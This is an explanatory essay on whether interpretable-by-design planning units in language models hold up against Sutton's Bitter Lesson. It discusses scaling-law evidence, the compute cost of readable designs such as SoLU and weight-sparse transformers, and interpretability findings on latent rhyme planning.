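# Whether interpretable-by-design planning structure survives scaling and competition

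## Readable planning units and the argument that scale makes them unnecessary

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Ordinary models have no designated place for what they will write a paragraph from now. Some researchers build models with planning units, which are designated parts of a model or its output that represent upcoming content spanning several tokens. A planning unit can be a prediction of the whole next sentence, a set of named topics, or a written list of steps that comes before the answer. These units are attractive because a person or monitoring program that can read them can check what the system is about to produce.

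The best-known objection comes from Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and reward. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), his short essay, argues that methods with built-in human knowledge repeatedly lose in the long run to general methods that use more computation. If that holds for planning units too, larger ordinary models will eventually outperform models built with them.

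### Predicting the next token

Before training, developers cut text into tokens. The network reads a run of them and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares that guess with the token that did come next. For a text of T tokens, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The penalty at each position is 0.69 if the network gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred. An optimiser adjusts the network's weights to lower the average penalty, over trillions of tokens for a modern model. To write, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Later training changes the probabilities but not this procedure.

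The formula has no term for a plan, yet long text seems to need one. Suppose a tenant asks a model for a letter to a landlord. The first paragraph reports that the boiler failed on 3 November, the second describes two earlier requests that the landlord ignored, and the third requests a repair within fourteen days and mentions the city's housing office. The dates in the first two paragraphs are included to support the deadline in the third. A writer who had not yet thought of the deadline might well leave them out.

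A network could handle this in its ordinary hidden activations, the numbers passed between layers, simply because some information about what the later text will require makes the earlier tokens easier to predict. That would be a latent plan, and there is some evidence that ordinary models form them. An explicit plan sits in a planning unit, so an inspector knows where to look for it.

### What an inspector would see

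What the inspector finds there depends a great deal on the design, and the tenant's letter shows how much.

In some models the planning unit is an extra level of processing, where a module works on a coarser scale than tokens, for example with one vector (a long list of numbers) per sentence. The ConceptLM model in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) has such a module, which runs on a sequence shorter than the token sequence by a fixed factor. Its lead over a baseline widened as the training texts grew from 512 to 2,048 tokens, which fits the idea that a coarse level helps with long-range structure. But someone inspecting a sentence-level unit just before the letter's third paragraph would see perhaps a thousand numbers. A reader can't interpret them until a decoder turns them into something like "please repair the boiler within fourteen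 days", and the accuracy of that text depends on the decoder.

A planning unit can also be a named variable. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents an eight-billion-parameter model whose makers trace each generated token to concepts, which are named topics or attributes that a human can understand. For the letter, the inspector might see "heating", "formal complaint" and "deadline", each with a strength. The inspector can read these labels without a decoder, but they leave out most of the plan, such as which paragraph comes last or how many days the landlord gets. It is also debatable whether an active label describes the coming text or just the present sentence.

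The most familiar readable planning unit is a written outline. The model first writes "1. State the fault and its date. 2. List the ignored requests. 3. Ask for repair within fourteen days; mention the housing office", and then writes the letter. Anyone can read the outline, but the model may then write a different letter, or may have decided on the letter's shape in a way the outline omits. Being able to inspect a unit does not guarantee that the model acts on it. This is also true of vectors and labels, though fluent prose probably makes it easier to forget.

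All of these differ from the more common approach, post-hoc interpretability, in which researchers train a model in the ordinary way and then try to reverse-engineer what it learned. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* contrasts the company's approach with this one and calls post-hoc results partial and often unreliable, though Guide Labs has a rival product and so is not neutral. In a model that is interpretable by design, the architecture, the training objective and the data all push some internal variables to have a readable meaning from the start. Written reasoning fits this division awkwardly. It needs no special architecture, and it is readable mainly because the model learned to write from people.

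### Sutton's argument in five premises

Sutton starts from the falling price of computation. Researchers, he says, mostly work as if the computer they have were the computer they will always have. In that situation human knowledge is one of the few ways to do better. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation arrives, and methods that can absorb it pull ahead. Set out as premises, with one addition that the case against planning units needs, the argument goes like this:

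1. Built-in knowledge helps at first. Sutton says that it always does, and that it is also satisfying to the researcher.
2. Its advantage shrinks as compute grows. He does not list this separately, but it follows from his account of why knowledge pays when compute is scarce, and from his remark that the approach "plateaus".
3. It then holds progress back. Knowledge complicates a method and makes it less able to use more computation. It also takes up researchers' time and loyalty.
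4. General search and learning overtake it. These are the two methods that, in his view, seem to scale without limit.
5. Planning units are built-in knowledge of this kind.

The last premise is not Sutton's, and without it the other four do not apply to sentence vectors or outlines. He does give it some support when he warns that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run", because the idea that a writer settles the points, then the paragraphs, then the sentences is a theory of how people think they write.

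Chess is Sutton's first example and the best documented. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using massive search. Many computer-chess researchers had spent years on programs that used human understanding of the game, and Sutton recalls that they took the result badly. They said that brute force might have won this time, but it was not a general strategy or the way people played.

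According to Michael Nielsen's notes on the essay, Deep Blue evaluated up to about 200 million positions a second on custom chips and scored each one with roughly 8,000 features. Many of these features came from experts who had studied games that its predecessors lost. For example, a pawn in front of a rook normally blocks it, but if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value of an open file. Its builders thought this feature was critical in the second game of the match. Sutton's lead example was therefore a hybrid that combined large-scale search with a good deal of what premise 1 describes.

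DeepMind's AlphaZero provided the purer case two decades later. It started with only the rules and, by playing against itself, learned chess, Go and shogi to a superhuman level with no hand-made features. That is premise 4 as Sutton states it. Nielsen guesses, while admitting he has no evidence, that the same approach would have lost heavily to Deep Blue in 1997. He complains that "ultimately" in Sutton's essay could mean five years or a hundred, and somebody choosing a design now needs to know which.

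The blog post *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* recounts that the conventional chess program Stockfish was trailing the self-taught Leela in 2019. Stockfish's developers then trained a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's best, put it inside their own search code, and won. This seems to count only partly against Sutton's bitter lesson, though the post treats it as a defeat. Stockfish gave up its hand-written judgement of positions, as Sutton would have advised, but kept the very efficient search its developers had engineered.

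### Does the advantage shrink?

Experiments can test premise 2 more directly than the others, and physics offers the cleanest tests. If you rotate a molecule, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network can learn this from examples, or its designers can build it in, which makes the network "equivariant". Sutton lists symmetries among the things people should not build in.

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared a standard transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) with an equivariant one on predicting how rigid objects move and collide. They varied training compute a thousandfold, and the equivariant model did better at every budget by a similar factor, so its advantage did not shrink. However, adding randomly rotated copies of the training data closed most of the gap in data efficiency. Two models with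 the same theoretical compute could also differ tenfold in real training time, partly because the equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently. Brehmer and colleagues also acknowledge that prominent work on protein folding had found no benefit in equivariance and dropped it.

A later result is harder to reconcile with premise 2. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. They measured the scaling exponent, which describes how fast loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.14 for the network with no built-in symmetry and 0.40 for the one with the richest. Ten times the compute therefore cut the loss by about 28 percent in the first case and about 60 percent in the second, so the structured model's lead grew with scale. The lead also grew with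 hours of training time. Penalising an unconstrained architecture for breaking the symmetry did not improve the exponent. These were academic-scale models, each small enough for a single graphics processor, and plain transformers were too unstable on the task to serve as the baseline.

This probably doesn't carry over very far to language. Rotational symmetry is exactly true, so a network that respects it never has to unlearn anything, but nobody has an exact law for how a written text is structured. Nielsen quotes the DeepMind researcher Danilo Rezende, who argues that the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically, as it is in writing. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of the dispute between scale and structure, similarly notes that the force-field result comes from a setting where the relevant symmetry is unambiguous, and that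 comparable measurements are missing for models that work through language. The physics does still show that premise 2 is not a general law.

The classic study for language is *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022). They trained about a hundred models of ten architectures, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and found that the ranking changed with size. The Evolved Transformer, a variant that mixes in convolutions, had a slightly lower loss than the plain transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) and a higher one at the largest (1.55 against 1.49). The plain transformer's performance rose most steeply with compute, though it was not the best at every size. Tay and colleagues concluded that new inductive biases, the assumptions built into an architecture, "can be indeed quite risky".

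One of their losing designs, the Funnel Transformer, is relevant to planning units because it handles text in coarser pieces. It shortens the sequence as it passes up the layers of the encoder, the part of the network that reads the input. Its largest version had the same loss (1.61) as a plain transformer that used slightly less compute per pass, but it scored much lower on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests (68.0 against 78.3).

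The study supports Sutton less than it first appears to, though. An automated search designed the Evolved Transformer, so its decline isn't evidence against building human knowledge into models. Tay and colleagues also trained every model for the same number of steps regardless of size, and later work suggests that such choices can hide how well an architecture scales.

The results of that later work are mixed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that came before them. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By contrast, refinements made to transformers since 2017 gave modest gains that did not depend on scale. All of these models were tiny, with under 30 million parameters. Merrill, Li and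 colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, brought recurrence back in a much larger model. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a seven-billion-parameter transformer with recurrent ones and matched the original on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49 percent fewer training tokens. They found no reliable difference in the scaling exponents, so the benefit looks like a constant factor that does not grow with scale.

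In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) changed the scaling exponent itself by making the network deeper partway through training. A standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to match this network at 10^20 operations, and 1.8 times as much at a budget twelve times larger. Unlike Tay and colleagues, they worked out a separate training recipe for each architecture, and they suspect earlier studies missed the effect because those studies lacked such recipes.

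So architecture can matter at scale, and its advantage there can shrink, hold or grow. But this offers limited support for planning units, because the structures that succeeded were recurrent layers and added depth, which change how a network computes without giving an inspector anything to read.

### Are planning units the kind of knowledge he meant?

Sutton allows for some structure. He writes that modern vision networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariances. Convolution applies the same small filter everywhere in an image. Rodney Brooks picked up this example in *A Better Lesson*, a reply published about a week after Sutton's essay. People designed convolution because they knew that an object can appear anywhere in the frame, and a network that had to learn this for itself would need vastly more computation. Brooks thinks that human ingenuity has moved into architectures,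 training regimes and labelled data, and that a fair comparison would count all of it.

Brehmer and colleagues concede that even their transformer baseline is hardly "free from inductive biases", since without position labels it treats its input as an unordered set. Language models also start from their designers' choices about tokens, attention and depth. If all of this counted as built-in knowledge, the bitter lesson would be an argument against every system it is supposed to favour. Sutton puts it better when he says that designers should build in methods that can find and capture complexity, but not the content those methods are meant to find.

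The letter's planning units differ on that test. A designer who assigns one vector to each sentence sets the size of the planning units but leaves their contents to training. That choice builds in some human knowledge, which could be wrong for material that does not come in sentences, such as computer code. Named labels are closer to what Sutton warns about, because somebody has to choose the names. Written steps fix almost nothing in advance, since the model can write whatever helps, at any length, and can write more steps with more computation. Premise 5 is therefore strong for labels, moderate for sentence vectors and weak for written reasoning.

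Language models may also benefit from more specialised structure than they have now. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained over 6,000 small language models, replacing the standard activation functions (the fixed curves that transform a network's intermediate numbers) with curves tuned to one kind of text. The change amounts to 128 numbers, and it helped on all seven of their datasets. But curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on natural language and code. A general architecture seems to lose some performance in every domain, and a specialised one can lose more outside its own. The models had at most 120 million parameters, so nobody knows yet whether the gains hold in larger ones.

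People who cite the bitter lesson against planning units usually assume that ordinary language models are the general method that wins. But when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this to Sutton in *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether they are an instance of the lesson at all, since they use massive computation but also take in a great deal of human knowledge from human text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models the next method relying on human knowledge to lose to a more general one. Patel objected that developers already add reinforcement learning to language models, and that models now solve olympiad mathematics. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to ordinary planning than to learning how the world works.

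If Sutton is right, ordinary language models and those with sentence vectors will both lose to other approaches, so the lesson gives little reason to prefer either. Written reasoning is again an exception. When developers reward a model for correct answers, the steps it writes along the way can change by trial and error, which is much closer to what Sutton recommends than imitating text.

### Performance is the only thing the lesson measures

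The essay's examples are all scored by games won, words recognised or pictures labelled correctly. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* points out that the goal is easy to quantify in all these fields. Such scores don't measure whether an overseer could have read the model's plan for the tenant's letter before the model wrote it. Someone could accept all five premises, expect the readable model to fall behind, and still want it for work where an unnoticed bad plan does more harm than a slightly worse letter.

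That choice carries a capability tax, meaning the performance lost or the extra compute needed because a model is built to be inspectable. Whether the tax stays constant or grows with scale depends on premise 2. If a readable model always needs 1.3 times the compute of an ordinary one, a developer can plan for it. If the multiple rises with every generation, the tax is greatest for the largest models, which are presumably the ones that most need inspecting. Even a small, constant tax is a disadvantage for a company whose rivals may choose not to make their models inspectable, so developers might abandon the structure even if the tax doesn't grow.

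## Measuring what a readable design costs in capability

AI safety researchers use "alignment tax" to mean everything a developer gives up to get a system that does what its overseers intend. The "capability tax" is the part that comes from making the system inspectable alone. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, helped popularise the older term in a 2019 talk and credited it to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano distinguished reducing the tax from getting people to accept it. Somebody has to measure the capability tax before anyone can sensibly argue about whether to accept it.

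### What the bill includes

Loss at equal compute is the easiest item to measure. A researcher trains a readable model and an ordinary one on the same text with the same amount of compute, then compares their average penalty per token. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses the information in text, and as an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so the comparison would miss any difficulty a readable design caused at that stage.

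Benchmark scores catch some of what loss misses. Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability, as the Funnel Transformer's SuperGLUE result showed.

Inference uses the developer's compute each time somebody runs the model. If the model writes a forty-token outline before a 300-token letter, it generates about 13 percent more text, however little compute its training took. For models with named topics, a person or another model also has to label the training text. Engineering effort is the hardest item to quantify. Comparing models by operation count also hides slow code, which was part of the trouble with Brehmer and colleagues' equivariant networks.

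### Three ways to fall behind

Researchers summarise how loss falls with training compute in a scaling law, a curve they fit to models of several sizes:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-b}$$

C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, the level the fitted curve approaches as compute grows. Some of it reflects unpredictability in the text, since no amount of training would let a model predict whether a tenant's boiler failed on 3 November or 4 November. The exponent b controls how fast the rest of the loss falls, and A sets how high the curve starts. If you subtract E from the loss and plot the remainder against compute on logarithmic axes, you get a straight line with slope −b.

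A readable model can have a worse value for any of these three numbers. The compute multiplier helps to compare these cases. It is the readable model's compute divided by the ordinary model's when both reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues use essentially this measure, which they call compute-equivalent gain, and treat it as a function of compute instead of a single number.

With a constant offset, A is higher by some percentage while b and E are unchanged, so the two lines on the logarithmic plot are parallel and the multiplier is the same at every budget.

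If the readable model has a worse scaling exponent, its compute disadvantage grows with scale. Suppose it matches the ordinary model at some small budget, but its exponent is 0.055 and the ordinary model's is 0.060. Ignoring the floor E, once the ordinary model's compute has grown a thousandfold, the readable model needs 1.9 times as much to match it. After a millionfold increase, it needs 3.5 times as much. LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, had a larger disadvantage of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from small experiments to 2023 budgets and estimated that an LSTM would need about 350 times the compute of an early transformer, though they warn that the exact figure is sensitive to the fitted exponent.

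A higher irreducible loss is worse still. Suppose the irreducible loss is 1.90 for the ordinary model and 1.95 for the readable one, and both have an exponent of 0.093. The readable model then needs about 2.5 times as much compute as the ordinary model to reach a loss of 2.5, and 22 times as much to reach 2.1. With enough compute, the ordinary model gets below 1.95, a loss the readable model can never reach.

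So only the constant offset remains a constant factor. "Offset" here means a fixed percentage of the reducible loss (the part above E). If a readable model's loss is instead worse by a fixed amount, say 0.05 at every size, it has the higher floor of the last example, even though the handicap looks mild and stable.

Comparing models at only one size cannot distinguish the three cases, because one point on each curve is consistent with all of them. This limits what can be concluded from the loss offset that Guide Labs measured for Steerling-8B. Small experiments can also mislead in either direction. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could hurt small models but help large ones, and nobody would find out without using the compute to test it on large models.

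How much extra compute a readable design needs also depends on the model it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate from the literature that mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their weights for each token, are about twice as compute-efficient as standard ones. A readable design that needs 1.2 times the compute of a standard transformer would then need about 2.4 times that of a mixture-of-experts model, unless its developers can use the same technique. Multiplying separately measured factors like this is risky, though. The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested should have given a 21.7-fold gain if their separate effects simply multiplied, but together they gave a 7.9-fold gain.

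People have spent years finding good settings for ordinary transformers, which puts a new design at an unfair disadvantage. Some of its measured loss in capability may just come from poor tuning.

### Why a small gap in loss is expensive

Take the simplest case, with no floor. The ordinary model's loss is $A\,C^{-b}$, and the readable model's loss is higher by a fraction d at every budget. Let m be the multiplier. The two losses are equal when

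$$(1+d)\,A\,(mC)^{-b} = A\,C^{-b}$$

A and C cancel, which leaves

$$m = (1+d)^{1/b}$$

For language models, b is small, roughly 0.05 to 0.06 in OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws when fitted without a loss floor. With b = 0.06, the power 1/b is almost 17, so a readable model with 1 percent higher loss needs about 1.18 times the compute to close the gap. A model with 3 percent higher loss needs about 1.64 times, and one with 5 percent needs about 2.25 times.

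Doubling the training compute of such a model lowers its loss by only about 4 percent, and ten times the compute lowers it by 13 percent. Closing even a small gap in loss can therefore take much more compute.

An irreducible term changes the sum in two ways that pull against each other. If L is the ordinary model's total loss and both models share the floor E, the formula becomes

$$m = \left(1 + \frac{d\,L}{L-E}\right)^{1/b}$$

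With a floor, the gap is measured as a share of the reducible loss, the part that compute can still remove, and that share is larger than d. But fits with a floor also give a larger b, which shrinks the multiplier. Gundlach and colleagues used a floor of 1.9 and got an exponent of 0.093. For a model with a total loss of 2.5, only 0.6 is reducible, so a 3 percent gap in total loss is a 12.5 percent gap in reducible loss. The multiplier is then about 3.5, compared with 1.64 in the simple version. It would be 2.1 with the exponent of 0.154 from another well-known study, which used different text and tokenized it differently.

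Closer to the loss floor, the same percentage gap corresponds to a larger compute multiplier. At a total loss of 2.1, with the exponent still at 0.093, a 3 percent gap means a multiplier of 19. This suggests that any single conversion from loss to compute is a rough guide, accurate to within a factor of about two for small gaps and less accurate for large ones. Anyone quoting a multiplier should state the floor and exponent used to calculate it.

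### Turning compute into delay

The multiplier of 2.25 is easier to understand as a delay. Training methods keep improving, so the compute needed for a given level of ability falls each year. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore wait until the readable model matches today's ordinary one.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly it falls. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. Next they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, which shows how much capability extra compute buys on its own. The best models were gaining more capability each year than their extra compute explained, and Ho and colleagues converted the surplus back into compute. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a fixed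 capability falls about sixfold a year. The delay in years is then

$$t = \frac{\ln m}{\ln 6}$$

The estimate is very uncertain. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a fourfold yearly gain, and using only Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold one, a result that Ho and colleagues find suspicious. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

| Compute multiplier | Delay at 4× a year | Delay at 6× a year | Delay at 20× a year |
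|---|---|---|---|
| 1.18 | 1 month | 1 month | under 1 month |
| 1.64 | 4 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 2.25 | 7 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 100 | 3.3 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 1,000 | 5.0 years | 3.9 years | 2.3 years |

The middle column depends on several assumptions, some of them doubtful. One is that every improvement to ordinary models works equally well in the readable design. Another is that a multiplier measured on pretraining loss also applies to benchmark scores, which depend on later training as well. A third is that the budget stays fixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a figure of about 4.1 times a year for growth in the compute budgets of notable models, and a developer whose budget grew at that pace could make up a factor of 100 in about 1.4 years instead of 2.6. Ordinary models would also have improved by then, so the readable design would still lag behind them.

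Ho and colleagues also had to assume that the yearly gain is the same for small and large training runs, because they lacked the data to test it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects that assumption, citing Gundlach and colleagues, and argues that algorithmic progress has so far helped large runs more. A model that needs 100 times the compute to match an ordinary model performs like an ordinary model trained on a hundredth of its compute. If the best improvements only help large runs, such a model would benefit less from them, and its real delay would be longer than the table shows. The correction is probably small for multipliers near 1 or 2.

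### Softmax linear units, a tax close to zero

The capability lost by making a network readable can vary widely, as two designs without planning units show. Both aim to make the small parts of a network readable. They try to solve the problem that a typical neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated things, so nobody can say what it means. A leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network has more useful concepts than neurons and packs several into each.

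In 2022 Anthropic tried a softmax linear unit in place of the usual activation function. It multiplies each neuron's input by that neuron's share of a softmax taken over the whole layer, so the most active neurons suppress the weaker ones:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

More neurons then responded to one recognisable concept. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) describes this as a gain made without sacrificing language-modelling performance. By the measures above, the loss in capability was roughly zero.

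However, the new function hurt performance until Anthropic's researchers added a normalisation step after it, and they suspected that this step let the network scale suppressed activations back up and keep using them. If so, many features that mattered to the loss might no longer line up with any neuron, and might be harder to study than in an ordinary model. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) raise the same concern that softly reducing activity can mask neurons with several meanings without removing them.

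A readable design that shows no drop in capability should arouse some suspicion. If the network packs concepts together because this lowers the loss, then forcing one concept into each neuron, in a network of the same size, should raise it. If the loss doesn't change, either the packing never helped much or it has moved somewhere we can't see. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks, and a partly readable model with no visible drop in capability can easily create it. A measured drop is therefore hard to interpret without also measuring how much of the model's work passes through the readable part.

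### Weight-sparse transformers, a tax of 100 to 1,000

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all of their weights to be exactly zero. Each weight is a connection, so each neuron in these networks has only a few inputs and outputs, which makes it difficult to spread one concept over many neurons.

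To enforce sparsity, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and sets the rest to zero, keeping the same fraction in every matrix. The network starts dense, with nearly all its weights in use, and the program gradually lowers the number it keeps, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remains. The program also limits nonzero activations to one in four, a much looser restriction.

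To measure the benefit, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string of text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. At the same pretraining loss, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense models' circuits.

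The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quote, another records which kind it was, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string. A different circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this that a long enough list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. Long lists did cause this error, both in that model and in dense models of similar ability. By most standards, the researchers understood these circuits, but each one took about a day of a researcher's time, and the tasks are much simpler than planning a letter.

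Larger models improve the trade-off between capability and small circuits. At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the loss worse. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both. Training then has more positions in which to put those weights, so the network can express more, and each neuron ends up with fewer connections. The gain has limits so far, since Gao and colleagues had trouble going past tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

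These sparse networks also need more compute, because the extra zeros still take up room in the computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times the training and inference compute of a dense model with comparable capability. With an exponent of 0.06 and no floor, that means a loss 32 to 51 percent higher at equal compute. The same factor corresponds to 2.6 to 3.9 years in the table, but even after that wait, each answer would still take more compute than the same answer from a dense model. Nobody has published a scaling exponent for these networks against dense ones, so the factor could be better or much worse at the frontier.

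Some of the inefficiency of sparse training is fixable. Many neurons go dead during training, for instance, and better software would help. But Gao and colleagues regard hardware as a fundamental obstacle. Graphics processors get their speed by moving solid blocks of numbers and multiplying them in specialised circuits. On Nvidia's H100, those circuits perform about 989 trillion operations a second, against about 60 trillion for the general-purpose circuits that could skip scattered zeros. Purpose-built chips would still need extra wiring to send each nonzero weight to the right place, so they could not match the density of chips designed for full matrices. Parts of the training procedure also stay dense, because it has to compute how every weight would change, including the zeros, before selecting which to keep. Gao and colleagues therefore think that training an interpretable frontier model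 this way is infeasible, and they suggest aiming for a series of research models up to about the level of GPT-3, from 2020.

### What the money buys

Later work has made the benefit look less certain. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on three simple English tasks. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, though on one task the advantage was slight and appeared in only some of them. The search for circuits was a problem because it also succeeded on a nonsense task. When the model had to answer "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The real version, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

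In another test, the full model handled one type of sentence correctly 81 percent of the time, but many of the circuits extracted from it got almost all sentences of that type wrong. The search may therefore assemble small circuits that don't work the way the full model does. Drori attributes the problem to the search procedure rather than to sparse training itself, but the 16-fold figure relies on the same kind of search.

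Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied individual weights rather than circuits, asking how many make sense. They set one weight to zero, noted where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A weight counted only if the rule also worked on new text. About 15 percent of the nonzero weights passed in OpenAI's sparse model and about 10 percent in Drori's, against 1.5 percent in Drori's dense model and 0.4 percent in another dense one. Sparsity therefore raised the share at least sixfold, but a developer who accepted a very large loss of capability would still have no reliable short description for most of the nonzero weights.

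A gentler kind of sparsity might cost far less. Korznikov and colleagues left the weights alone and allowed only a few neurons per layer to be active at any moment. They trained 35 five-layer models on children's stories and fitted a law for the loss in terms of the layer's width, M, and the number of active neurons, K:

$$L = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}$$

By this law, cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 leaves the loss unchanged if the layer becomes about 2.3 times wider. The model that Korznikov and colleagues studied most closely had layers eight times as wide as those of a dense model with the same loss. In an automatic test of whether a description of a neuron predicts when it fires, its neurons scored 0.87 and the dense model's scored 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues hope that highly sparse models need not give up performance, and they point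 to mixture-of-experts models, which add width with little extra computation. But their own design computes a value for every neuron before choosing the top few, so its extra width does require more computation. The law was also fitted to tiny models and has no irreducible term, so it could easily become inaccurate at larger sizes.

### Explaining an ordinary model instead

Gao and colleagues also tried to avoid this loss of capability with a method they call bridges. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. At each stage, a small translator converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another converts them back. They train the pair to be interchangeable, so that a computation can start in one model and finish in the other with nearly the same prediction.

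A researcher can then alter a readable part of the sparse network and transfer the change to the dense one. In one test, researchers changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single, and the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second test, on line endings in code, worked less well. Both tests used four-layer models, and the results are preliminary.

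If bridges worked at scale, users would get the ordinary model with no loss of capability, and the developer would need to do sparse training only once, perhaps on a narrow range of text that matters for safety, such as examples of deception. But the readable network would then be a model of the ordinary one, which makes this post-hoc interpretability again, and it can be wrong about the network it describes. Leo Gao seems content with that direction, though in a post titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the need to pretrain an interpretable model a downside, which the team accepts because the circuits come out so clean.

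Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) do without the second network. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, they approximate a weight matrix from a finished dense model as the product of two sparse matrices. Each number passed between the two sparse matrices has only a few connections in and out, and a researcher can switch it off to see what it does. Applied to one matrix at a time, the method matched the accuracy of methods that train a replacement network, with less than 1 percent of their data. It also worked on a single matrix of a 27-billion-parameter model. Replacing every attention and feed-forward matrix at once took some further training, and they did that only in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019.

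## How ordinary transformers plan without built-in planning units

A planning unit could justify the loss in capability it causes by helping a model plan, or by letting people read plans the model would have made anyway. The value of either benefit depends on what ordinary transformers already do. They are trained to predict one token at a time, so it isn't obvious that they look ahead at all. Until 2025, most evidence that they do came from researchers who decoded future words from a model's activations without checking whether the model used that information.

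### A rhyme chosen before the line

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of planning because the first line restricts the last word of the second well before the model writes it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model had improvised, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

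To look inside the model, researchers trained a more readable network to imitate part of it. This network breaks the model's activations into 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a topic. At the line break after "grab it", before the model had written the second line, features for the rhyming sound activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. The "rabbit" features had also helped to produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with an animal. Suppressing both candidates and adding a feature for "green" changed the last word when they did it at the line break, but had no effect at other tokens. Across 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line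 end with the injected word 70 percent of the time.

This is good evidence that the model can plan a line, but weaker evidence of how often it does. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tool missed the features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on the same model.

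### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the rabbit result into a definition. Suppose a model has read n tokens and holds an internal representation of some word t. It is planning if that representation does two things:

- Forward planning: it causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1.
- Backward planning: it causes the model to write a context in which t fits.

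Forward planning alone is not enough, because a model can represent a future word without using it to choose the words before it. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would write the word in between, "is", whatever the capital was.

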